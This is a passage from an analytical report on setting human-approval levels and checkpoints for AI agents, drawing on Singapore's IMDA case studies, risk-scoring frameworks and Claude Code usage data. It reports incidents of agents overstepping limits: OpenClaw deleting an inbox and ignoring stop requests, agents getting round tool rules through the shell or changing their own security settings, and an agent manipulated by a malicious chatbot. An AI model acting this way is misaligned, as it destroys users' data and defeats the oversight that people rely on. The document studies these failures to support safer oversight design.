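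Unlike the other two questions, the question about feasibility concerns the reviewers rather than the harm. If nobody can realistically review an action, a company might conclude that the agent should take it unsupervised, or that the agent shouldn't take it at all. Dayos labels its tiers only by severity and reversibility, so it is unclear how feasibility affects the choice of tier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* has a better rule for actions that cannot wait for a person. The machine may take them only if they fall within limits that an accountable person has set beforehand and can be reversed within a time the organisation can tolerate. If an action outside those limits cannot wait for approval, the machine cannot take it.

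### MSD's pathways and ExxonMobil's cap

The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, works in nearly the opposite direction from Dayos. It first assigns an agent one of five levels of agency, based on factors such as its permissions, data and human oversight. The level then determines how much scrutiny the project gets. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's enterprise architects for review and, where appropriate, testing. Before enabling the highest levels, MSD is adding software that enforces its policies on agents while they run. This is a sensible way to divide reviewers' attention in a company with 75,000 employees. It doesn't establish that the proposed level is right for the task, though a reviewer may object.

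By default, MSD also restricts agents that come with a vendor's software to acting within that software. The vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly on its own product but never on actions in a customer's other systems. This restriction reduces the risk without requiring human approval.

ExxonMobil, whose staff wrote *Separating Capability from Permission*, sets an Allowed Autonomy Level from A1 to A5. At A1, a person calls on the agent for single tasks. At A2, the agent only gives advice. At A3, it carries out workflows under supervision. At A4, people set goals and constraints without approving individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies. Assessors start with the highest level that the agent's capability supports and move down until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company should not deploy the application without redesigning it. This rule covers cases like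 Dayos's third tier.

Two deployed systems run at different levels largely because people can check and reverse the work of one but not the other. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of A4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the result. A3 is acceptable because staff can check the repairs against the original data and reverse them. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could run at A3 but is limited to advice at A2, because nobody can independently verify its conclusions in the same way and the company can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

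The framework also never allows an agent to run above the level of accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept. This is useful because it forces a manager to take responsibility for the decision. But it is a weak measure of safety, because willingness to accept blame varies with temperament, insurance and who gets hurt, and a reckless company could accept a great deal of it. The framework also relies on ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires to determine whether a risk is acceptable, and readers are told to use their own.

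### Scoring the invoice agent under TrustX ARC

TrustX's ARC is specific enough to try out. In it, Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. An agent is high-risk if it scores a 3 on any dimension or has the top level of autonomy. Otherwise, it is medium-risk if it scores any 2s and low-risk if it scores all 1s.

The table shows scores for three versions of the invoice agent, based on the written criteria. The first needs approval only for payments above the limit. The second needs approval for every action. The third can draft payments but has no connection to the bank, and a clerk submits the drafts.

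| Dimension | Approval above the limit | Approval for everything | Drafts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling (errors carried into later steps) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| System reach | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Blast radius (how far harm spreads) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Persistence (memory) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 3 | 3 | 1 |
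| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk (harm from combining data) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths (routes by which data can leave) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **24** | **23** | **20** |
| **Average** | **2.00** | **1.92** | **1.67** |
| **Tier** | **High** | **High** | **Medium** |

Having a person approve every action lowers the total by only one point and leaves the tier unchanged, because the agent can still execute payments, reach a third party's system and do something irreversible. Removing the bank connection changes the tier. Safin and Balta call this kind of design "write staging". The agent writes to a provisional record, and its work takes effect only after a separate step, so an error leads to nothing worse than a discarded draft. They argue that this may justify giving the agent more autonomy.

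Liu and colleagues rate payment agents as less risky than their own criteria support. Their typical transaction agent, which they describe as executing purchases and payments, gets an average of 1.25 and a medium tier. They give it 1 for reversibility and 1 for action authority, but the rubric defines a 1 for action authority as "read-only or advisory" and a 3 as "full transaction execution authority". A 3 would immediately make the agent high-risk. They concede that scoring is subjective, and this example suggests that a company should have two people score each agent separately.

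The tiers are also rather coarse. None of the seven typical agents in the paper is low-risk. Even a code-completion tool is rated medium, because it remembers the session and sees confidential code. Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that many low risks should not offset one high risk. That reasoning is persuasive for choosing which agents need close examination, but less useful for choosing a level, since a decision-support tool that never acts can share the high tier with a surgical robot. ARC attaches controls to the high tier, such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, but it takes the level of autonomy as a fixed input.

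### When the level is part of the score

ARC's treatment of autonomy is one example of a wider problem with choosing the level of human involvement from the risk. IMDA lists autonomy among the factors that raise likelihood and defines it partly by the level of human involvement, so a company needs to know the level before it can work out the risk. Suppose a clerk must approve each of an agent's payments. Few wrong payments go out, so the agent scores as low-risk, and company policy lets low-risk agents run without approval. Once the approvals stop, more wrong payments go out, the score rises, and the policy requires approval again.

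Singapore's other authorities use autonomy in the same way. In October 2026 Josephine Teo told parliament that limits on AI should reflect the sensitivity of the data and systems, the degree of autonomy, how severe the harm could be and how easily it could be remedied, The Business Times reported. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, proposed rating AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and Chambers' *Fintech 2026* explains reliance as the degree of human involvement. MAS issued final guidelines, which cover AI agents, on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Including the level of human involvement in a risk score is circular only when a company uses the score to choose that level. A regulator can include it when judging which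 existing systems matter most, because somebody has already chosen the level.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) counts human approval twice. Its impact scale reserves the top score of 10 for agents that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. Its autonomy scale gives the lowest score to agents that need approval for every action. Adding an approval step therefore lowers both scores, although a wrong trade that the reviewer misses costs as much as before.

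One way to avoid this circularity is to leave the level of autonomy out of the risk score. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) adds up weighted scores for the number of systems affected, the extra privileges the action needs, the sensitivity of the data, the difficulty of reversal and the uncertainty of the evidence, and only then assigns a level of autonomy. Dayos's questions also leave out autonomy. A company can do much the same with IMDA's list if it ignores approvals and scores the autonomy factor only as IMDA describes it, by whether the agent follows a set procedure or plans its own work.

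But then the company doesn't know whether the level it has chosen reduces the risk enough. ExxonMobil's method addresses this by testing one proposed level at a time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the invoice agent handles a batch of 190 small payments averaging $1,500 and ten large ones averaging $20,000, and sends 1 per cent of payments to the wrong account. The company will tolerate an expected loss of $3,500 per batch.

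| Proposed level | Clerk catches 80% of errors | Clerk catches 40% | Clerk catches 40%, and software blocks half the errors first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observes | $4,850 | $4,850 | $2,425 |
| Human approves (large payments) | $3,250 | $4,050 | $2,025 |
| Collaborate (all payments) | $970 | $2,910 | $1,455 |

With an attentive clerk, the company rejects "human observes" and can accept "human approves". If the clerk catches only 40 per cent of errors, the company has to move down to "collaborate". The reasoning is not circular, because the level stays fixed during each calculation. The remaining difficulty is estimating the catch rate, which few companies know, and a company that guesses optimistically can justify almost any level.

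The last column adds a control that needs no clerk, such as software that blocks payments to accounts not on a verified list of suppliers. With this control, the company meets its target at every level, including the one with no approvals. On these figures, it could let the agent pay all 200 invoices unattended.

### Rare and severe harm

That conclusion depends on an average, the expected loss of $2,425 per batch. With the software in place, the company loses little or nothing in most batches, but in about 5 per cent of them at least one of the ten large payments goes wrong. The loss could be $150,000 for a machine, which a small firm might not survive. A company should therefore set a second limit, on the largest single loss it can bear, and require approval for any payment that could exceed it, whatever the average loss.

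Averaging across the factors of a score has a similar effect. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) rates systems from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how quickly their policy changes. It then takes a weighted average and suggests a mandatory set of controls for scores of 2.5 or more. If a system has the worst score of 3 for both reversibility and blast radius, 2 for autonomy and 1 for policy change, equal weights give an average of 2.25. This is below the threshold for mandatory controls, though the system's errors are permanent and spread as far as the scale allows. If the institution gives reversibility and blast radius a weight of 0.4 each and the others 0.1 each, the score rises to 2.7. The institution chooses the weights, so the result depends on whether someone anticipated such a case.

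Minimum thresholds can also exclude rare but catastrophic risks. In GovTech's method, as Khoo and colleagues describe it, a company sets minimums for impact and likelihood. If a risk must meet both, a minimum of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood would exclude a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 2 but keep a moderate, frequent one. A company could avoid this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely.

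Liu and colleagues designed ARC to prevent averages from masking a single severe risk, and it does so by rating a task high risk if any score is 3. The highest score also decides between the other two tiers, since a single 2 is enough for medium risk and a task is low risk only if every score is 1. The average, which they say separates low from medium risk, therefore has no effect as the rules are written.

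*Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses conditions instead of a total and applies them to individual actions rather than whole agents. An action may run with full autonomy only if an error would do little harm, the system can undo it quickly and automatically, an independent check exists, and attackers can't influence the inputs. If an action has serious consequences or is hard to reverse, and there is time for an informed review, a person must approve it. If no independent check exists and either the stakes or the exposure to attackers is high, the machine may only advise. By these rules, the $20,000 payment needs approval however well the agent has performed. If no independent software can match the invoice to an order, the agent should not pay at all, because the invoice comes from an outsider who may be a fraudster.

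The conditions overlap. A high-stakes action that is quickly reversible, independently checkable and closed to attackers qualifies both for approval of each action and for autonomy within preset limits. The company must also decide what counts as "high". But each decision is visible, and good scores for memory and data cannot offset the fact that a payment is irreversible.

A company can skip scoring for the obvious cases. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study on an open-source personal agent, lists examples of actions that need human review, including financial transactions, running code in live systems, deleting critical data and sending messages on an organisation's behalf. It would let agents fully automate low-risk work. A fixed list is crude, since it treats a $5 refund like a $150,000 purchase, but it is much harder to manipulate than a score.

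### Accepting the residual risk

No level of human involvement removes all the risk. IMDA advises organisations to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but gives no test for this. Khoo and colleagues explain that this risk is hard to estimate because a filter trained on past prompt injections may miss a new kind, and because two capabilities that are safe separately, such as reading confidential files and sending emails, may be dangerous together.

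The kind of harm also matters, because a company can choose to accept its own losses but has less freedom to impose losses on other people. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards is not enough if it leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company then needs ways to intervene while the agent is working, such as requiring confirmation before high-impact actions. On that view, it could use the "human observes" level for an agent that occasionally misdirects the company's own money, but it could not leave an agent unattended if it might wrongly cut off a patient's prescription.

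*Builder, Defender, Breaker* allows only a named person to accept residual risk, decide to disable a control, or widen the limits within which an agent may act alone. That person must be independent of the team that builds or runs the AI models. Requiring independence seems sensible, because the team that wants to launch the agent will often supply the estimates used in the decision, such as the agent's error rate and the share of its errors that the clerk catches.

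## How setting and experience change the level

A level of human involvement based on a task's risk suits only the setting in which the company assessed that risk. If a new sales assistant takes over supervising the invoice agent from a trained accounts clerk, the same approval step protects less, because the assistant cannot tell whether a payment matches its order. IMDA also warns that when agents take over entry-level work, staff may lose basic operational knowledge and be unable to do critical tasks by hand when an agent fails. A clerk hired after the company adopted the agent may never have processed an invoice, so a level that suits today's staff may not suit their successors.

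The level also depends on whether the agent works on test or live systems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for assessing banks' agents, treats an agent with read-only access to an isolated test environment as a different risk from the same product with access to live systems. In a test environment, the invoice agent could pay 200 dummy invoices unattended, and a mistake would not affect any supplier.

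Agents that look harmless individually can create more risk when they work together. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. A company that assesses each agent separately may let all three run unattended without ever assessing the payment system they form. Agents can also work against each other. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. A company therefore has to choose a level for the whole chain as well as for each agent.

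### Stability Solutions' internal and external agents

Exposure to untrusted input is the difference that mattered most to Stability Solutions, a blockchain company based in the US and Singapore and one of IMDA's case studies. It runs 26 agents around the clock in a system called L3 (a product name, not an autonomy level). The agents archive information from across the company, write daily briefings, fix network problems and help write code. Stability gives L3 as much information as possible so that it can coordinate teams, for example by telling engineers when a planned upgrade could disrupt marketing events.

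Stability then built Howard, an agent that answers outsiders' questions about the company and L3. Howard does much less than the internal agents, but strangers can write to it and try to extract trade secrets or personal data. Stability therefore gave Howard explicit rules against disclosing sensitive information and a separate memory that holds only what L3's agents select for it. Employees also check outsiders' messages before Howard receives them.

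Singapore's four levels don't cover this last control, in which people approve an agent's inputs, because the levels are based on approval of its actions. Howard could answer every question without approval, which would count as "human observes", even if an employee read every message before Howard received it. The separate memory has a weakness too, because it relies on other agents to judge what is safe to share.

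Stability expects to stop checking messages once Howard is safer and more reliable. It should base that decision on tests that attack Howard, because thousands of good answers to polite customers are little evidence of how it would respond to someone trying to manipulate it. When Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer, they built a malicious chatbot for one agent to talk to. In some cases the agent opened arbitrary web addresses because the chatbot told it to. An internal agent that reads customers' emails or browses the web faces the same danger, so knowing that an agent is internal doesn't replace checking where its inputs come from.

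### GovTech's gradual rollout

IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, because testing cannot reveal everything they will do. A company can start with trained users, a few approved tools, or low-risk internal systems.

GovTech did all three with its coding agents. It introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only its own employees could use agents, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. It also barred connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside tools. Meanwhile, it set up central logging, built a route to approved MCP servers and tested its safeguards by attacking them. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA described it, extends the agents to developers in other government agencies and later to vendors and contractors.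 Approved MCP connections start with the design tool Figma.

Most of these steps change who uses the agents and what the agents can reach, but not the level of human involvement. The exception is a change GovTech made to reduce the load on people approving commands. Users can now run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, where fewer commands need approval. GovTech limited the damage a command could do before relaxing the approval requirement, which seems the right order.

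### Evidence for raising or lowering a level

IMDA's case study gives no error rate or incident count that GovTech required before the second phase. IMDA's general advice is more specific about when to review an agent, with triggers that include a new model or tool, a change in the business, unusual behaviour, worse performance and new regulation. IMDA counts an adjustment to autonomy as a material change, like a model update, that may require a full governance review. Refining a prompt can go through a lighter review.

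A company that wants to raise a level needs a long record. Suppose the invoice agent has proposed 200 payments and a careful clerk has found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. When no errors appear, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by the number of cases, if the cases are independent. To show that the rate is below 0.5 per cent, the company needs about 600 error-free payments, and for 0.1 per cent about 3,000. Any payment the clerk corrected counts as an error, because without the clerk it would have gone out wrong. If the clerk misses errors, the record understates the error rate.

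The record also covers only one version of the agent and one mix of work. If the vendor replaces the model, or the company adds foreign suppliers, the 600 payments become weaker evidence. Better safeguards can also justify a higher level. Dayos does not let its agent handle software releases or security changes, but it plans to reconsider some of these restrictions once checks by other agents and real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in use.

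Lowering a level should take much less evidence than raising one. One payment to a fraudster's account may be enough, since it reveals a weakness that the fraudster can use again. If the company turns out to have been too cautious, it has lost some hours of a clerk's time.

### The effective level in Claude Code

Even if a company does all this, its agents may run at a different level in practice (the effective level), because users may change the settings or approve requests without reading them. The best public data on effective levels are about Claude Code. It asked users by default to approve commands and file changes until August 2026, when Anthropic made an automated check the default on most subscription plans.

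Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

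By the middle of 2026, many users had loosened the settings themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Of active users of the command-line version, 49.5 per cent had written their own rule allowing some of these commands. Many of these rules were broader than they looked. For example, allowing any command that starts with "python" in effect allows everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

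These figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The 62 per cent includes developers who turned off approval requests for just one harmless command as well as those who never see a request. Even so, a company whose policy is "human approves" cannot assume that its developers work that way.

### Earned trust or loss of control

Anthropic interprets its February results as a change in users' strategy as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Sessions by Anthropic's own staff fit this interpretation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users also seem to save their attention for larger decisions, since they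 reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes but a much smaller share of its individual requests.

The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent could have happened without any increase in supervision. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, which does not count as an interruption. Once the requests stop, the user has to interrupt the agent to make the same correction. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In 32 per cent of cases they gave missing context or corrections, but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent they already had enough help to continue alone.

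The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users are unusual, and may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, that the default settings push newcomers towards approvals, and that software is unusually easy to test (a lawyer, for example, cannot run a contract to see whether it works).

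Other evidence points towards a loss of control as tasks become more complex. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, but it means that people are least involved in highly complex tasks, where mistakes are hardest to spot.

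Reviewing an agent's finished code is a poor substitute for checking its actions, because it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a database or publishing a password. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample of about 200 is too small to rule out a moderate link.

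Each reading is probably right about some sessions. Bypassing checks carries little risk in a disposable test environment, and an expert who watches the agent may supervise it better than a novice who approves two hundred requests one by one. But bypassing checks is dangerous on a computer with passwords for live systems, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls switching off all permission requests unsafe in most situations. Anthropic's figures show that the effective level often exceeds the default, but they do not separate these cases, so they cannot show how often that is reckless.

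### Assisted evaluation and autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues' test for autonomy, which they call an assisted evaluation, starts with the agent working alone and adds help until it reaches a required success rate. If the invoice agent failed the unaided round, the later rounds could work like this:

1. A clerk answers the agent's requests for approval but gives no other help, as at level 4.
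2. The clerk also gives advice, such as which of two similarly named suppliers sent the invoice. This is level 3.
3. The clerk edits the plan and takes over some invoices, as at level 2.
4. The clerk directs the work and calls on the agent for parts of it, as at level 1.

The clerk records every contribution, and the evaluator uses the record of the first successful round to assign the level. An agent at level 1 needs all five rounds, including the unaided one, and running them all is expensive. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects, then giving less help if the agent succeeds or more if it fails. The result depends on the required success rate and on who gives the help, since an experienced accountant's advice may get the agent through a round that it would fail with a trainee's.

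The test could support an autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give a working copy of the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

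A certificate would cover the agent that the outside body tested, in its intended environment. It would provide little information about an agent whose users can change the approval rules. If Claude Code had held a certificate based on its old default settings, a quarter of interactive sessions would have begun outside the tested conditions. A certificate for such a product would have to cover its most permissive setting, or the developer would have to lock the settings.

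### HAS-Bench's experiment with human participation

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests what different amounts of human participation contribute to AI agents' work on 397 tasks in retail, telecoms, air travel, coding, research and bargaining. Its scale runs from A1, where the agent works alone, to A5, where a human drives the work. The study compared A1 with A3, an equal partnership in which the human can answer questions, comment on drafts and authorise or refuse actions. In one task, an agent had to move a passenger to the cheapest economy flights. Working alone, it kept the original business cabin and changed the booking without authorisation. At A3, it asked about the cabin, got approval and made the right change.

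Participation at A3 raised the share of tasks passed by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models. On 35 tasks with actions that required human authorisation, it raised the share completed without an unauthorised action by 26.9 points. The benefit depended on the agent. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.2, apparently because it could not use the help.

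Wu and colleagues also tried A4, where the human takes more initiative, with GPT-4.1 on coding and research.

| Human participation | Coding tasks passed | Research tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (A1) | 39.1% | 13.3% |
| Equal partnership (A3) | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Human takes more initiative (A4) | 63.5% | 70.0% |

Moving from A3 to A4 turned 27 failures into successes but also turned 13 successes into failures, because the human's input came too early or distracted the agent. In research, the counts were eight and seven. In this test, "more initiative" meant only that the human supplied prepared information once, at a fixed point.

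GPT-4.1 simulated the humans in these experiments and also judged many of the results. Simulated humans don't get tired or rush, so the gains may be larger than real reviewers would provide. Wu and colleagues also built many tasks so that the human had information the agent lacked, which makes some benefit almost inevitable. All five models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, which may need less help.

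The number of contributions a human makes is a poor measure of their control. In bargaining tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, the human took almost 94 per cent of the steps, yet the pair passed none of the tasks. The kind of participation also matters. When GPT-4.1 could only ask questions, it avoided unauthorised actions in 51 per cent of the tasks that required authorisation, compared with 100 per cent when the human could only approve or refuse actions.

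### Agent Reliability Profiles

Neither test shows whether the employees of a particular bank pay attention. Hsu and colleagues address this with the Agent Reliability Profile, published as a draft for comment in September 2026. It is a document that states how autonomously an agent works, in what context, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. The most relevant here of its five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4, are T2 and T3. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

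Hsu and colleagues classify a bank's agent as T3 rather than T2 if the logs show that reviewers approve by reflex, even when the software requires approval. They ask for evidence of how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, whether they can see what an action will affect, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. They also suggest planting wrong but harmless proposals among the real ones to see how many the reviewers catch, and blocking the planted ones before they take effect.

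The planted errors are the most useful part, because the other figures are ambiguous. A clerk who rejects 1 per cent of payments may be catching every mistake of an agent that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, or missing nine out of ten mistakes of an agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the bank plants 20 wrong payments and the clerk catches 17, the second explanation becomes very unlikely, though the result is still consistent with a catch rate anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent.

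Classifying a neglected T2 agent as T3 may still be too generous. T3 relies on a person who can take over when the agent asks, so Hsu and colleagues would test how quickly that person responds, how long they need to take control competently, and what the agent does in the meantime. Someone who approves everything by reflex may be no better at taking over, and an agent designed for T2 may never have learned when to ask. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a well-designed T4 agent, which works without approval but within limits enforced by software, can be safer than a T3 agent with an unreliable person behind it.

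A profile can be based on the bank's own statements, the bank's own tests, or tests by an independent assessor, and its overall grade is that of its weakest part. Even an independent assessor would need the bank's approval logs, because no outside test can reproduce how the bank's staff behave on an ordinary day. In the worked examples, a profile is valid for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first.

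Nobody has yet established which approval times or rejection rates distinguish careful review from automatic approval, and Hsu and colleagues call for field tests. They also want safeguards against using the results to punish staff. A reviewer who fears for their job could reject a few sound payments each week to look attentive. Tests with planted errors are harder to cheat on, because the reviewer does not know which payments contain them.

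## Approval checkpoints and how they are enforced

A reviewer can stop a wrong payment only if the agent waits before making it. A checkpoint makes it wait, and most of the mechanism is ordinary software outside the model. Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay a supplier $20,000, and the company requires approval for payments above $5,000:

1. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the action, the amount, the receiving account and the invoice. No money moves yet, because the model only produces text and the software around it carries out the call.
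2. That software compares the call with the company's rules and finds that the amount is above the limit.
3. It holds the call, stores a copy and sends the clerk a request.
4. The clerk reads a summary with the supplier, the amount, the account and the matching order, and a warning that the account number changed last week.
5. The clerk approves or refuses.
6. The software carries out the stored call or tells the agent about the refusal, then logs the request, the answer, the time and the clerk's name.

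OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, implements this sequence for shell commands. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the software stores each command with its folder and session, and rejects the command if any of these changes after the request. Without the stored copy, a clerk could approve one payment and the agent could send another. If an approved command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to check that the script has not changed since the approval.

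The reviewer can allow a command once, allow it always or deny it. According to OpenClaw's *Approvals*, "always" covers only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. The list of pending requests shows when each one expires. It also shows the full command below a shortened version, because a command that starts harmlessly can end with a deletion.

The log must also be protected from deletion. IMDA recommends logs from which nobody can delete records of an agent's failures. By default, OpenClaw wrote its log to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) of OpenClaw tells users to move the log.

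### When to stop and how to answer

IMDA gives four triggers for a checkpoint. The last column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in healthcare or law; actions that may create liability | Changing a supplier's bank details |
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data; sending communications; making payments | Paying a supplier |
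| Atypical | Opening a database outside the agent's work; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | An invoice for three times the supplier's usual amount |
| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user chooses | Any invoice from a supplier the clerk doesn't know |

Software can recognise a payment or a deletion fairly easily from the tool the agent calls. It can recognise high stakes only if somebody has already decided which records are sensitive. Recognising atypical behaviour requires a history to compare against, so this trigger gives little protection in the first weeks or with a new supplier. The user-defined trigger adds to the company's rules. A cautious clerk can ask to see more payments, but should not be able to waive the company's limit.

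IMDA also varies how the person responds depending on the action. For a simple request, such as database access, the person approves or rejects. For an agent's plan, it may be more productive to let the person edit it. A reviewer who can only approve or reject has to explain the mistake and wait for a new plan, which makes it tempting to approve one with a small error. For high-risk actions, a company can require a written justification before the person decides. This should apply to approvals as well as rejections, because approving becomes the easier choice if only rejections need a reason. OpenClaw would need an addition to support this, because it lets a reviewer type a reason but does not store it.

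IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear, with additions such as the action's risk or a confidence score. It also warns that the reasoning an agent displays may not faithfully explain what it does. The important facts in a summary should therefore come from the stored call. If the agent writes the summary itself, a fraudster could manipulate it into describing the fraudster's account as the supplier's new one.

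### Rules in the software and instructions in the prompt

A company could try to create a checkpoint by telling the agent to get approval before paying anyone. This is much weaker than a software rule, which applies to the tool call whatever the model has read or written. The model processes the instruction as text, along with the task, the documents and the rest of the conversation, and may not follow it. IMDA accepts that prompts can signal when approval is necessary, but advises companies to enforce approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass a prompt or "forget" it.

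Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and set an approval checkpoint in the prompt: "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limited memory. The instruction was lost in the process, and OpenClaw deleted a large part of the inbox, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports. A screenshot on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog shows Yue sending three more prompts in three minutes telling the agent to stop, while it carried on.

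Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents, mostly coding agents, misusing their access to files. In 56 reports, the agent did not follow the user's instructions. It ignored them in 38 reports and lost them through compaction in 28, with some reports involving both. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot solve the compaction problem, because the instruction is no longer there to follow.

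However, a software rule only works if it covers every way the agent can take the action. In 77 of the reports, rules on an agent's built-in tools did not cover the shell. For example, an agent that could not open a file with its reading tool could print the same file with a shell command. Another 52 reports involved filters that check the wording of a command instead of its effect. If such a filter blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them with a line of Python. The best place for the invoice agent's rule is therefore the connection to the bank. If the bank rejects any transfer without an approval code, the rule holds however the agent tries to pay.

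The agent must also be unable to change the rule. IMDA recommends that a separate system, which the agent cannot change, control the off-switch, the logging and the limits on outgoing connections. The same reasoning applies to approval settings, and Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents changing the security settings of the editor they worked in. Users can also weaken a checkpoint by switching off approval requests. In Claude Code, rules that forbid an action still apply even then, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, so a company can keep a few absolute prohibitions.

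OpenClaw had the software for approvals but did not require it. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* let commands run without approval by default. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, which introduced an optional mode with an automated reviewer, left that default unchanged. A company that installs such an agent has to switch the checkpoint on and test it. IMDA suggests telling OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and checking that it pauses, shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. It also recommends testing the agent on long tasks and checking what it does after a refusal. A test on a long task might have revealed the problem that testing on Yue's small inbox did not.

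In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat approval gates as part of the software around the model. They warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective, which is a good reason to test the button.

### Refusing when nobody answers

Companies that require an agent to wait for approval also need a rule for when no one responds. IMDA suggests denying the action by default if supervisors are unreachable, or if the agent attempts something new that the company has no approval policy for.

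The argument for withholding payment until someone approves it is that a wrong payment can do more harm than a late one. If the clerk is ill and the agent doesn't pay, a supplier receives its money late, whereas the company may lose $20,000 for good if the agent pays without approval. Approval by default would also help a fraudster, who could time a false invoice for a public holiday. Refusing actions that no rule covers protects the company against harm it did not anticipate, such as an agent using a flaw in another company's booking system.

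According to its documentation, OpenClaw now denies a command that needs approval if no one can be reached to give it, although the owner can change this. The earlier default allowed the command. Someone who upgrades may find that unattended jobs stop working, which is annoying but easy to notice. A command wrongly allowed to run could go unnoticed until something valuable was missing.

Refusing an action can cause harm. If an agent detects that a thief is using a company card and needs approval to freeze it, refusing by default leaves the card open. The company should approve protective actions like this in advance, within narrow limits. A refusal can also leave work half done. If the agent has already marked an invoice as paid when the payment request expires, the ledger shows a payment that the supplier has not received. It is safer to place the checkpoint before the first change that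 depends on the payment, or to have the software reverse that change after a refusal.

### CodeBuddy, X0PA and OCBC

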